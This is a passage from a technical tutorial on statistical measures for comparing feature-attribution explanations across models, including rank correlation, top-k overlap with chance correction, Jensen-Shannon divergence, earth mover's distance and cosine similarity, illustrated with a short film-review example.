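Ranking by signed attributions instead of absolute ones raises Spearman's coefficient for A and B from 0.71 to 0.77, because *slow* now comes last in both. For A and C, which differ only in the sign of *slow*, it lowers the coefficient from 1.00 to 0.43. Kendall's coefficient is 0.47 for both the signed ranks of A and C and the absolute ranks of A and B, because each comparison has four discordant pairs. Spearman's is much lower for A and C (0.43, compared with 0.71) because a single word moves four places.

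Signed ranking, however, puts the strongest negative evidence at the bottom and the irrelevant features in the middle. A measure that gives extra weight to the top would then treat *slow* as the least important word in model A. Ranking by absolute value and comparing the signs separately is usually better.

### Why ordinary p-values are invalid for pixels

Statistical software usually reports a p-value with a rank correlation. The standard calculation assumes independent features, which neighbouring pixels are not. For $n$ independent features and two unrelated rankings without ties, the standard error of Kendall's coefficient is

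$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

When two 7 by 7 heat maps are compared, each has 49 cells, and a coefficient must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. Stretching both maps to 224 by 224 pixels lowers the threshold to about 0.006 without adding any information. Even 0.19 is too low, because neighbouring cells of the small maps are not independent either. Randomisation tests that preserve the spatial pattern are a better option.

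Even with a valid test, a significant correlation may be very weak. Jain and Wallace counted how often attention weights and gradients had a significant Kendall correlation. They noted that this frequency depended largely on text length, because a weak correlation tends to exist and is more likely to reach significance in longer texts. The test only assesses whether the correlation is zero, so a low p-value cannot show that two models' attributions are similar.

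Using larger features may help with both dependence and noise. Krishna and colleagues found that, on images, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 when the features were patches of similar pixels. Feature size may therefore matter a great deal, but the two results also come from different methods, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

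### Giving important features more weight

The simplest remedy is to calculate the coefficient for only the features of interest. If $F$ is the chosen set, and $C_F$ and $D_F$ are the concordant and discordant pairs within it, Kendall's coefficient without ties becomes

$$\tau_F = \frac{C_F - D_F}{|F|(|F| - 1)/2}$$

*MCIR* (2026) takes this approach when it adds near-copies of a feature to a dataset and calculates tau-b only for the original features. For loan decisions, the chosen features might be salary, credit score and existing debt. The coefficient can depend heavily on which features are chosen. For A and B, it is 1.00 for the content words (*film*, *slow* and *gripping*) but 0.33 for the three words with the largest attributions (*gripping*, *slow* and *but*). The analyst should therefore choose the features before seeing the attributions.

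Weighted versions of Kendall's coefficient keep all the features but count some pairs more than others. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, gives each pair a weight based on the ranks $r_i$ and $r_j$ of its members. Without ties, the formula is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. The models may rank a feature differently, so the analyst calculates the coefficient once with each model's ranks and averages the two results. In model A, the pair *slow* and *but* has a weight of 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, while *film* and *is* has 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.42. The weighted coefficient for A and B is 0.66.

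Vigna tested the measure on different ways of ranking about four million Wikipedia pages. Ranking by number of incoming links and ranking by PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages, produce very similar top-20 lists. But their ordinary Kendall correlation is only 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the weighted version. Among pages with one or two incoming links, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.31.

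Ordinary rank correlation can also be too high. A measure called closeness puts obscure pages at the top, yet its ordinary correlation with a corrected version, harmonic centrality, is 0.92, because the two agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages. Their weighted correlation is 0.28. Weighted correlation can also mislead, however, as it is 0.65 between closeness and PageRank, which Vigna describes as suspiciously high.

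How quickly the weights decline also matters. Nearly all the sensible Wikipedia rankings had a correlation of about 1.00 when the weights fell as the square of the rank, whereas logarithmic weights gave results that barely differed from the ordinary coefficient. A paper should state which version it used, because other authors use "weighted Kendall" for different formulas. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020), for example, gives swaps involving the $k$th rank a penalty of $1/k$ and ignores everything after the tenth.

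**Rank-biased overlap** (RBO) compares the top feature of each ranking, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced it in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010) to compare the results of search engines. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the sets of the top $d$ features in the two models,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

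The persistence parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights decline. We can think of $p$ as the probability that a reader who has looked at one rank continues to the next. Such a reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ ranks on average, which is 5 for $p = 0.8$, 10 for $p = 0.9$ and 20 for $p = 0.95$.

RBO also works when the two lists contain different features, as when LIME returns only the top few words for each model. Kendall's measure needs an extra rule for such lists, as *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) notes. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers RBO partly for this reason. In its simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 features, RBO changed smoothly, while the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of the orderings.

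For A and B, the overlap at depths one to six is 1, 1/2, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 1. But the sum continues to infinity, and with $p = 0.9$ more than half of the weight falls after the sixth word, so computing RBO requires an assumption about the overlap at those depths. If the last overlap continues forever, RBO is 0.92. If no further features match, it is 0.65. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that reports both a lower score and an upper limit. For complete attribution vectors, it makes more sense to assume that the last overlap continues, because identical rankings then score 1.

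| Measure | Models A and B, 6 words | 200-word example (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spearman | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Kendall | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The RBO score of 0.92 for the short sentence is much weaker evidence of agreement than the 0.87 for the long review. Under the same assumption, unrelated rankings of six words would have an average RBO of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for 200 words. A smaller $p$ would suit the short sentence better, since less of the weight would fall after its last word.

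### More than two models

Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. If $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that $m$ models give feature $i$, then without ties

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i \left(R_i - \frac{m(n+1)}{2}\right)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 when all the models rank the features identically and 0 when every feature has the same total rank. For the absolute attributions of models A, B and C, W is 0.87. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the m models is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, or 0.81 here.

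The expected value of W for unrelated rankings is $1/m$, so a W of 0.5 means no agreement between two models but considerable agreement among ten. W also doesn't show which models agree. Suppose five CNNs and five transformers have an average Spearman correlation of 0.9 within each architecture and 0.3 between architectures. Then W is 0.61, the same as if every pair of models had a correlation of 0.57. Reporting the average correlations within and between architectures separately is a better way to find out whether architecture matters.

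### The case for and against using ranks

Rank correlation's main advantage is that it ignores scale, so the analyst need not choose how to normalise the attributions. Many people also read explanations by rank. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 18 said they looked carefully at the order of the top features. All but one thought that the values from different attribution methods were not directly comparable. This objection to comparing values is weaker when both models are explained by the same method, because the relative sizes of the attributions may then be meaningful.

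The main disadvantage is that ranks discard those sizes. Suppose a model D gives the six words absolute attributions of 0.21, 0.19, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13, in the same order as model A. Every measure in this section would score A and D as identical, even if it gave the top ranks more weight. Yet A gets more than half of its total attribution from *gripping*, while D relies on all the words almost equally.

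*AGOP-IxG* (2026) found a similar problem on artificial data with known true attributions. On one dataset, SHAP and a new method had almost the same Spearman correlation with the truth (0.515 and 0.516), but the new method gave a much smaller share of its attribution to irrelevant features. Ranks can also make attributions look less similar than their sizes suggest. For most of the 10,000 images in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), attention weights and importance scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.05 but a cosine similarity (which uses sizes) above 0.7.

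Rank correlation over all features is most useful for tables with a modest number of columns, most of which matter. For text and images, it needs at least a second measure that concentrates on the important features. For time series, *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) combines Spearman's coefficient over all points with the overlap between the most important 10%. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation.

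## Top-k overlap and sign agreement

Top-k overlap compares only the sets of most important features. The analyst takes the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in each model and counts how many the two models share. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two sets,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

In the film review, models A and B have the same top three words (*gripping*, *slow* and *but*), so their top-3 overlap is 1. Their top-2 overlap is 0.5, because the second word is *slow* in A and *but* in B.

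### Jaccard similarity and intersection over union

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

$$J = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

The top-2 sets of A and B contain three different words and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. When both sets have $k$ features and their overlap is $s$, Jaccard similarity equals $s/(2-s)$. This is lower than the overlap except at 0 and 1, so a Jaccard score in one paper and an overlap score in another can differ even when the sets agree equally well. The conversion is exact for a single input but not for averages over inputs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.43 and an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 for the same sets of image regions, but converting the average overlap would give 0.28.

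Intersection over union, which Elangovan and Ting used to compare heat maps, is the same measure with the highlighted areas as the two sets. If the software highlights everything above a fixed value, the two areas can differ in size, which limits the score even when they overlap fully. For example, if one model's area covers 10% of a picture and lies entirely inside another's, which covers 40%, intersection over union is only 0.25. Highlighting the same share of each map, such as the top 20% of cells, avoids this difference in size.

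### Order and sign

Two models can share their top features but rank them differently or disagree about their direction. Krishna and colleagues defined three stricter measures for these cases. All three count only some of the shared features, and still divide by $k$:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in A_k \cap B_k : \mathrm{rank}_A(i) = \mathrm{rank}_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in A_k \cap B_k : \mathrm{sign}_A(i) = \mathrm{sign}_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

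Signed rank agreement counts the shared features that have both the same rank and the same sign. These are the scores for the top three words of the review:

| Measure, $k = 3$ | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A and C overlap perfectly, and only the two measures that use signs detect their disagreement over *slow*.

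Rank agreement is very strict. Suppose two models rank the same top ten features in the same order, except that one model puts a new feature at the top. Every other feature moves down one place, so top-10 rank agreement is 0, although the models share nine of their top ten features. A rank correlation over the shared features would be a more sensible measure in this case.

Sign agreement has a different weakness. It mixes disagreement about which features are in the top $k$ with disagreement about their signs. For the top two words of A and B it is 0.5, only because *slow* and *but* are not in both sets. No word in the sentence has opposite signs in these models. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses a measure that isolates direction. It scores an input 1 if every feature in either model's top $k$ has the same sign in the other model, and 0 otherwise.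 With $k = 2$, A and B score 1, and A and C score 0. One weak feature with an unstable sign is enough to bring the score to 0, so the share of these features with matching signs is probably more informative.

### Where the measures come from

Krishna and colleagues based these measures on their interviews with 25 data scientists, who considered two explanations to disagree if they differed in their top features, the order of those features, or their signs.

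The researchers then compared six attribution methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They trained four types of model on each of two tabular datasets: COMPAS (7 features about criminal defendants) and German Credit (20 features about loan applicants). For text, they used an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, and for images, they used ResNet-18, a CNN.

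On COMPAS, with $k = 5$, overlap tended to be somewhat higher than rank or sign agreement. Agreement was generally weaker on German Credit, and weaker still on the news articles. For the articles, the researchers set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement on the articles were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while overlap reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input.

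Scores were much higher on the images. LIME and KernelSHAP had an overlap of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92, rank agreement of 0.85 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. For these two methods the features were segments of the picture, because the researchers did not consider a set of top pixels meaningful. The segments came from outlines of whole objects, so each image probably had few of them, which makes a high overlap easier to reach.

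In an online study, 25 participants looked at pairs of COMPAS explanations and judged how far they agreed. In 68% of responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the rank correlation was highest. People may therefore see disagreement in differences that rank correlation misses, though even the highest correlation may have been low for some pairs of methods.

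All these results compare methods on a fixed model. The same formulas can compare two models, because they need only two attribution vectors over the same features. But scores from comparing methods can't be used to predict scores from comparing models, so an overlap of 0.95 between LIME and KernelSHAP on one CNN is no guide to the overlap between a CNN and a transformer under LIME.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured overlap and sign agreement between pairs of models using the same attribution method. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 BiLSTMs on news articles, varying only the initial weights, and compared two networks only on inputs they labeled the same way. On two of the tabular datasets, overlap and sign agreement gave nearly identical results, so the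 networks rarely gave opposite signs to a top feature they shared. On the other two datasets, sign agreement was lower.

Müller and colleagues also measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between attribution vectors. It usually gave very different results from the top-k measures, and which of the two showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the method. The difference is hard to interpret because they rescaled some of the distances by the largest one observed, and a rescaled distance of 0.5 has no fixed relation to an overlap of 0.5. All the networks within each dataset had the same architecture, so the study shows that the measures work for two models but provides no evidence about the effect of architecture.

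### The chance level

Two models that rank features at random will still share some of their top $k$. Fix the first model's set, and let the second model pick $k$ of the $d$ features at random. Each pick has a probability of $k/d$ of being in the first set, so the models share $k^2/d$ features on average, and the expected overlap is $k/d$. The probability of sharing exactly $r$ features is

$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

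For two random rankings of six words, the expected overlap between their top three is 0.5. The probabilities of sharing 0, 1, 2 and 3 words are 1/20, 9/20, 9/20 and 1/20, so random rankings would match the perfect overlap of A and B once in 20 times and share at least two words half the time.

Raw scores with different $k$ or $d$ are therefore not comparable. In the COMPAS results, an extreme case, any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and its chance level is 0.71. For 11 words of a 44-word article, the chance level is 0.25. Some of the drop in overlap that Krishna and colleagues found between tables and text would have occurred even if the methods had agreed equally well beyond chance.

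By contrast, the expected rank agreement between two random rankings is $1/d$ for every $k$, because the same feature holds a given rank in both with probability $1/d$. That is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for German Credit. On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as $k$ rose. Because the chance level is constant, the methods must have agreed better on the first few ranks than on later ones.

The usual correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result so that a perfect overlap still scores 1:

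$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{s - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

A score of 0 now means no more overlap than random rankings would have on average. Kuncheva derived this index in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007) to measure how consistently a feature-selection procedure picks the same features across runs. In one of her examples, with ten features in total, two runs share two of their top three, so the overlap is 0.67 and the corrected overlap is 0.52. For random rankings, she found that Jaccard similarity rose with $k$, while the corrected index stayed close to 0.

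The correction matters most when $k$ is a large share of $d$. It lowers an overlap of 0.8 for the top five of seven features to 0.30, but an overlap of 0.5 for the top ten of 200 words only to 0.47, which reverses the order of the two results.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, apply the same form of correction to models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. They measured how much the stretch of DNA with the highest attributions overlapped the known binding pattern. An earlier study had treated one protein, GATA1, as a partial failure. In Han and Kim's models, it ranked second of five both before correction (0.50) and after (0.48), so the correction did not raise its rank. The correction was more useful for two other proteins, where it showed that raw scores of about 0.01 were no better than chance.

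Other measures have different chance levels. For the top three of six features, expected Jaccard similarity is 0.37, compared with 0.5 for overlap. For the top 20 of 512 positions in a DNA sequence, Han and Kim give an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.020, about half the chance level of overlap. If positive and negative signs are equally likely and independent, expected sign agreement is $k/2d$, but it is higher when most attributions have the same sign.

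No simple formula reliably gives the score that an uninformative heat map would get. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) measures how much of a heat map falls on the left ventricle in heart ultrasound images. An uninformative map's score would not equal the ventricle's share of the image area, because a transformer's map keeps the structure of its token grid and a CNN's map keeps that of its coarse feature map. The discrepancy differs between the two architectures, so the analyst has to estimate the baseline by running random maps through each model's own pipeline.

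### Choosing k

The cut-off is arbitrary, and a tiny difference in attribution can decide which feature is included. Top-4 overlap between A and B is 0.75 because *film* comes fourth in A and *is* comes fourth in B. But in B, *is* scores 0.06 and *film* 0.03, and the gap in A is almost as small. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) points out that a fixed $k$ can exclude features that score nearly as high as the last one included, or include features that hardly matter. It lists fixed values of $k$ from earlier work that range from 1 to 11.

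A curve over $k$ makes the effect visible:

| $k$ | Overlap of A and B | Chance level | Corrected overlap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.20 |

Reporting only $k = 2$ would give the opposite impression of the same two models from reporting only $k = 3$. The curve of overlap against $k$ is smoother for longer inputs. Raw overlap always reaches 1 when $k = d$, so a rising curve may only reflect the rising chance level. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that too high a $k$ artificially boosts agreement. Apicella and colleagues report overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, which is a reasonable minimum. Rank-biased overlap summarizes the curve in one number, giving more weight to small values of $k$.

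Kamp and colleagues instead set $k$ for each sentence from its attributions. Their procedure selects each word that scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the sentence average. They tested it on a DistilBERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure selected 4.5 words on average for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators highlighted about 4.

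Agreement between integrated gradients and the other methods was higher than with a fixed $k$ of 4. Some of the increase may have come from the larger sets, because the study did not correct for chance agreement. The study's agreement measure also has an unusual scale, since for two sets of equal size it equals $k/|A_k \cup B_k|$, which is at least 0.5 even when the sets share no features.

Selecting peaks can change which words are compared. If we use absolute attributions and treat the last word as a peak when it scores higher than the word before it, the procedure picks *slow* and *gripping* in A but only *gripping* in B. It drops B's second most important word, *but*, because the adjacent word *gripping* scores higher. The method also needs features in a meaningful order, so it does not work for table columns.

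Sets of different sizes need a more general correction. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, provide one that also works for more than two models. If $p_i$ is the share of $m$ models that have feature $i$ in their set, and $\bar{k}$ is the average size of the sets, then

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{m}{m-1}\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{d}\right)}$$

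This gives 0.56 for the peaks of A and B. When all the sets have the same size, it equals the corrected overlap averaged over all pairs of models. For example, the top-2 sets of A, B and C score 0.50, the average of 0.25, 1 and 0.25.

### When overlap and rank correlation disagree

Top-k overlap can be high when rank correlation is low, and vice versa, because the two measures mostly depend on different features. In the earlier example of a 200-word review, where two models agreed only on the top ten words, top-10 overlap is 1 but the Kendall correlation averages 0.10.

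Conversely, two models can have a high rank correlation but no top-$k$ overlap. Suppose they rank 200 words identically, except that the first model's top five are the second model's sixth to tenth, and vice versa. Their Spearman correlation is above 0.999, but their top-5 overlap is 0. Raising $k$ to 10 would lift the overlap to 1, so the curve of overlap against $k$ would show that the models only swapped two neighbouring groups of words.

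The sizes of the attributions help determine which measure should get more weight. The top three words account for 92% of the total absolute attribution in model A and 87% in model B, so top-3 overlap covers most of what these models rely on. In model D from the previous section, the same three words account for only 57%, so top-3 overlap leaves out the other 43%.

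## Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity

Rank correlation and top-k overlap cannot distinguish model A from model D, whose attributions are nearly equal, because both measures ignore the attributions' sizes. Two other common measures use those sizes. Jensen-Shannon divergence treats each attribution vector as a probability distribution and measures how far apart the two distributions are. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors.

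### Jensen-Shannon divergence

A probability distribution has no negative entries and adds up to 1. The usual way to turn attributions into one is to divide their absolute values by the sum of those values:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

The absolute attributions of A and B already add up to 1, so they can serve directly as the distributions $P$ and $Q$.

Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

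$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it grows when $P$ puts a lot of weight where $Q$ puts little. It depends on which model comes first (0.34 bits from A to B, 0.38 from B to A), and there is no reason to put either first when comparing two models. It is also infinite if $Q$ gives exactly zero to any feature that $P$ uses, which is very common with Grad-CAM and LIME.

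Adding a tiny constant keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite but still oversensitive to zeros. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) tests measures on predictions of where people look in a picture. A map of one viewer's gaze got a much worse Kullback-Leibler score (6.19) than a map that favours the centre of every picture (1.24), because the viewer's map is blank over most of the picture. The viewer's map did better on Pearson correlation, 0.53 to 0.38.

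Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, called the mixture:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, because the mixture of the two distributions is zero only where both are zero. It also stays the same when the two models are swapped. *IHDec* (2026) gives the same two reasons for using it to measure how much removing part of a prompt changes a language model's output.

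| Word | A | B | Mixture | Contribution to the divergence (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| slow | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.032 |
| but | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.033 |
| gripping | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.540 | 0.001 |

The total divergence between A and B is 0.084 bits. More than three quarters of it comes from *slow* and *but*, the two words a reader would pick out as the real disagreement. With rank correlation, most of the disagreement came from *film*, *the* and *is*. The divergence between A and D is 0.18 bits, so by this measure A is closer to B than to D.

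Suppose somebody secretly picks model A or B by tossing a coin, then draws one word at random using that model's distribution. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the word gives about the coin toss. A coin toss holds one bit, so the divergence cannot exceed 1, however many features there are. It reaches 1 only when the models share no features, because any word then identifies the model.

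A simpler relative is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between A and B is 0.24, so 24% of one model's attribution would have to move to other words to match the other's. The remaining 76% is the overlap of the two distributions, which papers on heat maps often report as "similarity" or "histogram intersection". *Differentially Private Heatmaps* (2022) notes that this overlap is one minus the total variation distance.

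*eX2L* (2026), which trains networks by pushing heat maps apart, explains that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a mathematical distance, while the divergence itself is not. A distance must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a route through a third point cannot be shorter than the direct one. Suppose one model relies only on *slow*, another only on *gripping*, and a third equally on both. The divergence between the first two is 1 bit, but each is only 0.31 bits from the third, so the indirect route totals 0.62 bits and violates the inequality. With square roots, each step is 0.56, and their total of 1.12 exceeds the direct distance of 1. An analyst who wants to cluster many models by similarity should therefore use the square root, which is 0.29 for A and B.

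Papers also differ in the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the upper limit is 0.693 instead of 1, and the divergence between A and B is 0.058. Some papers report one minus the divergence, which for the same two vectors is 0.916 in bits. The standard function in SciPy, a Python library, returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default, which gives 0.24.

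### The choice of normalisation

Dividing absolute values by their sum is only one way to make a distribution, and the others can give very different results.

| Conversion | A and B (bits) | A and C (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absolute values, divided by their sum | 0.084 | 0 |
| Absolute values, min-max scaled, then divided by their sum | 0.123 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero, then divided by the sum | 0.057 | 0.157 |
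| Softmax of the absolute values | 0.002 | 0 |
| Separate entries for positive and negative values | 0.084 | 0.280 |

The main weakness of the standard conversion is that it discards signs, as the first row shows. A and C differ only in the sign of *slow*, so their divergence is exactly 0.

Softmax also nearly erases the difference between A and B. It replaces each attribution with its exponential before dividing by the sum, and the exponentials of numbers between 0 and 0.56 all lie between 1 and 1.75. *Gripping* falls from 56% of A's total to 24%, and every word ends up with a similar share in both models. The result also depends on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying them all by ten raises the softmax divergence from 0.002 to 0.028, while dividing by the sum gives 0.084 either way. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a tiny divergence if the paper doesn't state its normalisation.

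Setting negative values to zero preserves some information about sign, since *slow* then counts in C but not in A. But it discards any disagreement about negative evidence, such as the more negative attribution of *slow* in A than in B. A better way to keep the signs is to give each word two entries, one for positive attribution and one for negative. A and B still score 0.084, because no word has opposite signs in the two models, while A and C score 0.28. This conversion makes sense only for methods that produce signed attributions.

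Min-max scaling matters most for heat maps with a high background level, because it subtracts the smallest value from every cell. In A and B, it sets each model's weakest word to zero (*is* in A, *film* in B), and this alone accounts for most of the increase from 0.084 to 0.123.

### Nearness and earth mover's distance

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each feature only with its exact counterpart. This suits table columns, which have no natural distance between them, but neighbouring cells of a heat map often show the same object. Suppose one model's 14 by 14 heat map spreads all its weight evenly over a two by two square of cells, and a second model's map has the same square further to the right.

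| Shift of the square | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Earth mover's distance (cells) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 cell | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 cells | 1 | 2 |
| 12 cells | 1 | 12 |

Shifting a map by two cells gives the maximum divergence, the same as shifting it to the opposite edge of the picture. The divergence can therefore be the same whether one map highlights a bird's beak and the other its eye, or one highlights the bird and the other a tree.

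Differences in resolution cause a similar problem. Suppose a transformer's map on a 28 by 28 grid puts all its weight on one cell, and a CNN's map on a 14 by 14 grid puts all its weight on the larger cell that contains it. Splitting the CNN cell's weight equally among four smaller cells to match the finer grid gives a divergence of 0.55 bits, although both maps highlight the same region. Summing the transformer's weights within each larger cell to match the coarser grid gives a divergence of 0.

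Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, takes nearness into account. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and finds the cheapest way to fill the holes. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them,

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P, Q) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

where the amounts leaving each feature $i$ must add up to $p_i$ and the amounts arriving at each feature $j$ to $q_j$. *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) uses it for brain recordings, where the features are electrodes and the costs are the distances between them.

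To illustrate the plan with the film review, we count neighbouring words as one step apart. Turning A into B requires moving 0.13 from *slow* to *but*, 0.05 from *slow* to *is*, 0.04 from *gripping* to *but* and 0.02 from *film* to *the*. Each move is one step, so the distance is the total amount moved, 0.24. We count steps only for illustration, because the distance between two words in a sentence is a poor measure of how similar their roles are.

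The raw number depends on the size of the grid, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) divides it by the largest distance between any two pixels. This would turn the shifts of 2 and 12 cells into 0.11 and 0.65. Finding the best plan for moving the weight is also slow for large maps, so some researchers use a shortcut. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares predicted and true locations on a map, lists the cells row by row and adds up the differences between the two maps' running totals. This is fast but distorts distances. On a 14 by 14 grid, moving weight one cell to the right counts as a distance of 1, while moving it one cell down counts as 14.

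Another option is to blur both maps before computing an overlap or divergence. *Differentially Private Heatmaps* proves that if two distributions are close in earth mover's distance, their blurred versions are also close in Kullback-Leibler divergence and in overlap. The amount of blur is then another choice to report. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* found that a predicted region's overlap score dropped steeply if its blur differed from that of the true map, even when the region was in exactly the right place.

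### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity needs no conversion to a distribution, so it can keep the signs:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For A and B, the products of the attributions sum to 0.342 and the vectors have lengths 0.634 and 0.591, so the cosine is 0.91. For A and C it is lower, at 0.61, because the product for *slow* is negative.

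Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the attribution vectors. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) chose it so that the comparison would reflect differences in "explanatory logic" rather than scale. This is usually sensible when two architectures produce scores on different scales. However, a model whose features barely change its prediction can have a cosine similarity of 1 with a model whose features change it a lot.

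A cosine near 0 can mean either that two models focus on different words or that their signed attributions cancel. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compared language models that check building rules, fine-tuned in three ways: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA and QLoRA, which need fewer computing resources. The average cosine was 0.451 for LoRA and QLoRA, and 0.288 and 0.293 for the other two pairs. The paper interprets a value near 0 as a sign that the models focus on entirely different words, which holds for non-negative attributions but not always for signed ones. If one model gives two words 0.5 each and another gives them 0.5 and −0.5, the cosine is 0 although both models use the same words.

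A single large attribution can account for most of the cosine similarity. *Gripping* contributes 0.78 of the 0.91 between A and B, and the cosine similarity over the other five words is 0.61. In a more extreme case, two models both give one word 90% of their attribution and each gives the remaining 10% to a different word. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, even though they agree only on that one word.

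*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found something similar in the cosines used to compare word vectors inside language models. In the later layers, between one and five of the hundreds of dimensions determined almost all the variation in the cosine. In one layer of BERT, cosines computed without one dimension explained only about 5% of the variance in the original cosines. The parallel with attributions is imperfect because both models may really rely on the dominant word. Reporting the cosine with and without the top feature shows how much the attributions agree on the remaining features.

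### Unrelated vectors and Pearson correlation

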